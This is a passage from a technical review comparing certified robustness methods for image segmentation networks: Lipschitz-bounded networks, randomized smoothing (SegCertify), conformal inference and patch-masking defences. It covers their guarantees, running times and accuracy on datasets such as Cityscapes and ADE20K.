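Suppose that every pixel has a margin of 0.1 and the budget is 0.25. Each pixel on its own has a certified radius of 0.1/√2, or about 0.07, so the naive count certifies none of them. But each flip uses 0.1²/2 = 0.005 of the squared budget of 0.0625, so the attacker can flip at most 12 pixels, whatever the size of the image.

The 2025 paper uses this bound. It sorts the pixels by margin and adds up how much of the perturbation budget it takes to flip each one, smallest first, until the budget runs out. Sorting gives the exact optimum because every flipped pixel counts the same. For certified accuracy, pixels that are already wrong use none of the budget and count as lost from the start.

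This is a collective certificate that needs no receptive fields. The joint Lipschitz condition can rule out a single perturbation that changes the prediction at every pixel with a small certified radius, which ordinary smoothing can't do. The bound is pessimistic because it allows any change of the scores within the budget, including changes that no perturbed image would produce.

In *Fast Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena (2026) poses two questions from the attacker's side, and the same per-pixel squared budgets can be used to answer both. The first is how far pixel accuracy can fall under a perturbation of norm 0.25, which the sorted list of budgets limits. The second is how large a perturbation it takes to lower the accuracy by 30%. Adding up the smallest squared budgets for enough flips gives the smallest total that could be enough. With margins of 0.1, flipping 100 pixels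 takes a squared budget of at least 0.5, or a norm of at least 0.71.

The printed formula for the second question is wrong for pixel accuracy. To push the accuracy below a level γ, the attacker must get slightly more than a share 1 − γ of the pixels wrong, but the formula sums over a share γ. If all pixels are correct with equal margins and γ is 80%, this error doubles the certified budget. The published figures for the second question concern missed pixels of one class, for which the formula is right.

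### Street scenes, polyps and the factor of 600

On Cityscapes images of 1024 by 1024 pixels, the Lipschitz network had a certified accuracy of 81.8% at a budget of 0.1 and 77.3% at 0.17, which implies that the pixels lost between these budgets had margins of about 0.0009. Certifying each pixel separately at 0.17 would exclude every pixel with a margin below 0.24, so most of the certified accuracy probably comes from treating the budget as shared across pixels.

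Running and certifying the network took about 0.1 seconds per image on an A100 graphics card, compared with about 60 seconds for SegCertify on the same kind of card. The claim that the new method is around 600 times faster "with comparable certificates" comes from these timings.

The comparison uses different networks. The accuracies are close at the smaller budget, where SegCertify reached 83.1% with 80 runs of an unconstrained DeepLabV3. At the larger budget of 0.17, SegCertify reached 84.8% with 120 runs, more than seven points ahead of the Lipschitz network. With 60 runs, smoothing did far worse than the Lipschitz network at both budgets.

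Running the network also accounts for little of the 60 seconds. SegCertify took 59.8 seconds with 60 runs and 63.3 seconds with 120, so each extra run added about 0.06 seconds. Nearly all the remaining time presumably went into computing a p-value for each of a million pixels. But a p-value depends only on the vote count, and 120 runs allow at most 121 different counts. A program that calculated these p-values once and looked them up would need perhaps 5 to 7 seconds per image, which would reduce the factor from 600 to between 45 and 70.

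The third condition is a loss of clean accuracy. In the paper, the same architecture reached a pixel accuracy of 94.4% and an mIoU of 64.6 when trained without the constraint, and 92.1% and 51.8 with it. The constrained network's margins were still too small for useful certificates, so the certified figures come from networks trained to trade accuracy for larger margins.

A separate test compared the two certificates on the same network, using 128 by 128 pixel pet photographs and a perturbation budget of 0.1. SegCertify needed more than 1,000 noisy copies to beat the Lipschitz bound, which made it about 2,000 times slower. Smoothing's lead on Cityscapes therefore probably comes from its better, unconstrained network rather than a tighter certificate.

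The shared budget protects large regions better than small ones, because it limits the number of flipped pixels and not their share of an object. Twelve pixels hardly matter on a road but may be a whole distant pedestrian. The paper reports the lowest IoU that an attacker could force for the person class on Cityscapes:

| ℓ2 budget | Worst-case IoU for persons |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4 |
| 0.01 | 31.8 |
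| 0.025 | 21.2 |
| 0.05 | 11.4 |
| 0.1 | 3.8 |

Here the attacker can use the budget to remove correct person pixels or add false ones, and the algorithm searches over ways to split it between the two. The published formulas for the budget these changes require omit the factor 1/√2 from the radius. If the code omits it too, each reported value holds only for a budget about 30% smaller than the one shown.

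The paper also certifies a network that marks polyps in colonoscopy images. On average, an attacker could make it miss at most 61% of the polyp pixels at a budget of 0.1, and at most 87% at 0.3. Forcing the network to miss 85% takes an average budget of at least 0.56. This figure averages the budget over images instead of the damage, so a few images with large, clearly visible polyps can raise it above 0.3. One run took about 0.05 seconds, fast enough for use during an examination, but a guarantee of detecting 39% of the polyp pixels is weak.

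### Conformal inference: bounds from sampled perturbations

Conformal inference uses a calibration sample to predict the range of future values drawn in the same way. Hashemi and colleagues apply it to the class scores of a segmentation network. Their simplest version has five steps:

1. The user chooses a set of perturbations, such as all those with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.17, and a distribution over the set. The experiments use the uniform distribution.
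2. The network labels the image under a first sample of perturbations, which gives a centre and a typical spread for every class score at every pixel.
3. It labels the image under a fresh sample, 921 perturbations in the Cityscapes test. For each one, the procedure divides every score's distance from its centre by its spread and keeps only the largest ratio.
4. The second-largest of the 921 ratios becomes the cut-off, and every score receives an interval of cut-off times spread on either side of its centre.
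5. A pixel counts as robust if the interval for its predicted class lies entirely above the intervals for all other classes.

With about 99.9% confidence, at least 99% of perturbations drawn from the same distribution keep every score inside its interval, and so leave the predicted label of every robust pixel unchanged. The paper gives the confidence as 99.7%, which is correct for its larger runs with 8,000 samples. The guarantee needs no correction for multiple tests, because one ratio per perturbation covers all 2.5 million scores.

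For large networks, the intervals can be too wide. The improved version compresses the sampled outputs into a few dimensions and takes the convex hull of the points, the smallest convex region that contains them. It then applies the conformal step only to the distance between a new output and this region. That distance is usually much smaller than the variation of the scores, so the bounds are tighter.

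### Random perturbations are not attacks

SegCertify's certificate covers the worst perturbation within the radius, and its error probability concerns only the noise that the procedure draws. The conformal guarantee treats the perturbation itself as random, so it may cover nearly all perturbations without covering the one an attacker would choose.

This difference is very large in high dimensions. A random perturbation of norm 0.17 spreads over all 6.3 million colour values of a Cityscapes image, so its component along any fixed direction is typically about 0.00007. Suppose an attacker could flip a pixel's prediction by moving the image 0.001 in one particular direction, which takes less than a hundredth of the budget. A random perturbation would have to be about 15 standard deviations from the average to move the image that far. No realistic sample would include such a perturbation, so the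 procedure could count the pixel as robust.

Hashemi and colleagues compared their conformal method with smoothing by running an HRNetV2 network on 200 Cityscapes images and counting the pixels that each method could not certify. At radius 0.17, their method left 0.064% of the pixels uncertified, against 7% for SegCertify and 5% for AdaptiveCertify. At radius 0.82, the figures were 0.076%, 39% and 28%. The conformal share hardly changes when the radius grows almost fivefold, as one would expect if the sampled perturbations rarely affect the network, and the comparison has to be read with that in mind.

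Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the two guarantees differ. They suggest that a robust form of conformal inference could extend theirs to worst-case distributions with a modest penalty, and leave this to future work. The penalty may be larger than that, because robust versions allow for a limited shift away from the calibration distribution, whereas an attacker who always picks the same perturbation produces a distribution as far from uniform as possible.

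The method is better suited to disturbances that really are random, and it has the advantage of certifying the original network without noise training. The other experiments used two sets of medical images and one of street scenes, with 8,000 calibration samples and a guarantee for 99.9% of perturbations:

| Data | Parameters in the network | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (lungs) | 14.8 million | 5.6 minutes |
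| OCTA-500 (scans of retinal vessels) | 5.5 million | 9.8 minutes |
| CamVid (street scenes) | 12.5 million | 18.3 minutes |

Some of these tests perturbed the whole image, while others darkened randomly chosen bright pixels by varying amounts. To check how loose the bounds were, Hashemi and colleagues drew a million perturbations of one CamVid image. The scores covered about 53% of the certified range, and only about three of the million perturbations produced scores outside it, although the guarantee allows a thousand.

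*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) combines Lipschitz networks with conformal prediction for classifiers. It uses a Lipschitz constant to bound how far an attack can move the conformal scores, so that the prediction sets can still contain the true label when the input is attacked.

### Masking against patches

Certified ℓ2 radii are far too small to cover a printed sticker in a street scene. On an image of 512 by 512 pixels, a patch that turns 0.5% of the area from black to white has an ℓ2 norm of about 63. In *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) instead certify against an attacker who can fill one rectangle of limited size with any content. They describe their method, Demasked Smoothing, as the first to do this for segmentation.

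The version for **certified recovery** aims to return the right labels despite the patch:

1. It divides the image into vertical strips as wide as the largest allowed patch, and makes K copies of the image. Each copy shows every K-th strip and hides the rest, so each strip is visible in exactly one copy.
2. An inpainting model, which fills in missing parts of pictures, reconstructs the hidden strips of each copy.
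3. An ordinary segmentation network labels every reconstructed copy.
4. The most frequent label at each pixel becomes the output, and the pixel is certified if all K copies agree.

A patch can touch at most two neighbouring strips, so it can affect at most T = 2 copies. The certificate is deterministic and requires K ≥ 2T + 1 copies, which is 5 here. If all five copies agree on the clean image, at least three still agree after any patch attack, so the label keeps its majority.

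**Certified detection** gives a weaker guarantee, which is that an attacker can't change a certified pixel's label without raising an alert. The network labels the full image as usual, and the procedure compares these labels with the network's labels for copies that each have one strip hidden. A pixel is certified if its label on the clean image is the same in all copies. The strips are placed so that at least one of them covers the patch completely, wherever it is. The copy with that strip hidden looks the same with or without the attack, so its labels stay the same, and changing a certified pixel's label on the full image causes a disagreement that raises the alert.

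Wider strips reduce the number of copies. For an image 512 pixels wide and a patch 51 pixels wide, sliding a strip as wide as the patch across the image one pixel at a time takes 462 copies, whereas ten strips 100 pixels wide are enough.

The tests used ADE20K, a set of everyday scenes with 150 classes, and COCO-Stuff-10K. The patch could cover 1% of the image for detection and 0.5% for recovery.

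| Dataset and network | Goal | mIoU without attack | Pixels certified and correct | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K, BEiT-B | detection | 53.1 | 63.6% | 20.0% |
| ADE20K, BEiT-B | recovery | 24.9 | 46.2% | none |
| COCO-Stuff-10K, PSPNet | detection | 37.8 | 47.1% | 21.4% |
| COCO-Stuff-10K, PSPNet | recovery | 21.9 | 29.5% | none |

Recovery more than halves the mIoU on ADE20K because each copy shows only a fifth of the image and the inpainting model has to fill in the rest. Detection keeps the original labels, but it raises an alert on a fifth of the correctly labelled pixels even in unattacked images. Horizontal strips certified 31.7% for recovery on ADE20K, compared with 46.2% for vertical strips. Yatsura and colleagues attribute this to the horizon, since a vertical strip crosses most of a scene's background.

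Small objects remain a problem. For recovery, the method correctly certified an average of 41% of each class's pixels for classes that usually fill more than a fifth of an image, but only 13% over all classes. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because a patch can cover a small object completely. The user also has to know the largest possible patch size in advance.

The recovery certificate requires each pixel to survive every patch position, which makes it a naive collective certificate. The one-perturbation argument could improve it, although Yatsura and colleagues don't use it. With five copies, a patch affects one of only five neighbouring pairs of copies, or a single copy. If a pixel has four votes for its label and one against, and the patch affects the copy that disagrees, at least three of the four votes are safe and the label survives. One could count the pixels that survive an attack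 on each of the five pairs and take the smallest count. If the disagreeing copies were spread evenly, this would add 40% of the pixels with a four-to-one vote, without running the network again.

### Strength, cost and accuracy

The table sets the methods side by side. The times come from different hardware and images, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Method | Perturbations covered | Certainty | Network required | Time per image |
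|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegCertify | every one within an ℓ2 radius | 99.9% over the method's own noise | any, usually trained on noise | 63 to 93 seconds |
| Lipschitz network | every one within an ℓ2 budget | complete | constrained layers, no standard attention | 0.1 seconds |
| Conformal inference | at least 99% of random ones from a chosen set | 99.9% over the calibration sample | any | 210 seconds |
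| Masking | any content in one region of known size | complete | any, plus an inpainting model | 11 to 18 seconds of graphics-card time |

The networks also differ in size. The conformal test on Cityscapes used an HRNetV2 with 66 million parameters, and smoothing with a diffusion denoiser used two models with more than a billion parameters in total. Formal verifiers, which calculate the possible outputs of a network from its weights, can handle only much smaller networks. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* notes that verification competitions include only segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters. Hashemi and colleagues tried two such tools on their networks, and both ran out of memory.

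Supporters of Lipschitz networks object to smoothing mainly because it takes so much computation. Massena argues that its slowness rules out real-life deployment. Brau and colleagues add that the smoothed classifier is not an explicit function, and that greater confidence requires more computation. Slowness rules out smoothing for a car, which needs an answer in a fraction of a second, but matters much less for an X-ray that a doctor will read an hour later. Lipschitz networks also return a label for every pixel, so an attacker can't push a certified pixel into abstention, as can happen with SegCertify.

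The main arguments for smoothing are its accuracy and flexibility. According to Zargarbashi and colleagues, methods based on a network's internals often need adapting whenever a new kind of layer appears, while smoothing works with any model. They also list certified accuracies for ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14. A smoothed ResNet-50, a standard network of moderate size, reached 56.1% with 2,000 runs per image. The best Lipschitz network, LipNeXt-2B from 2026, reached 41.2% with one run, up from 35.0% for a 2023 model. According to the 2025 segmentation paper, its Lipschitz networks also struggle to match smoothing when smoothing can use many noisy copies or a diffusion model. The paper proposes combining the Lipschitz bound with receptive fields, which would rule out some of the impossible score changes that the bound now allows.

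Hashemi and colleagues criticise smoothing for its abstentions, for certifying the smoothed model instead of the original one, and for a union bound that weakens as the number of pixels grows. The union bound matters less than they suggest, because offsetting it takes few extra noisy copies. The abstentions are a real drawback, but they arise partly because smoothing covers the worst perturbation, which the conformal method does not.
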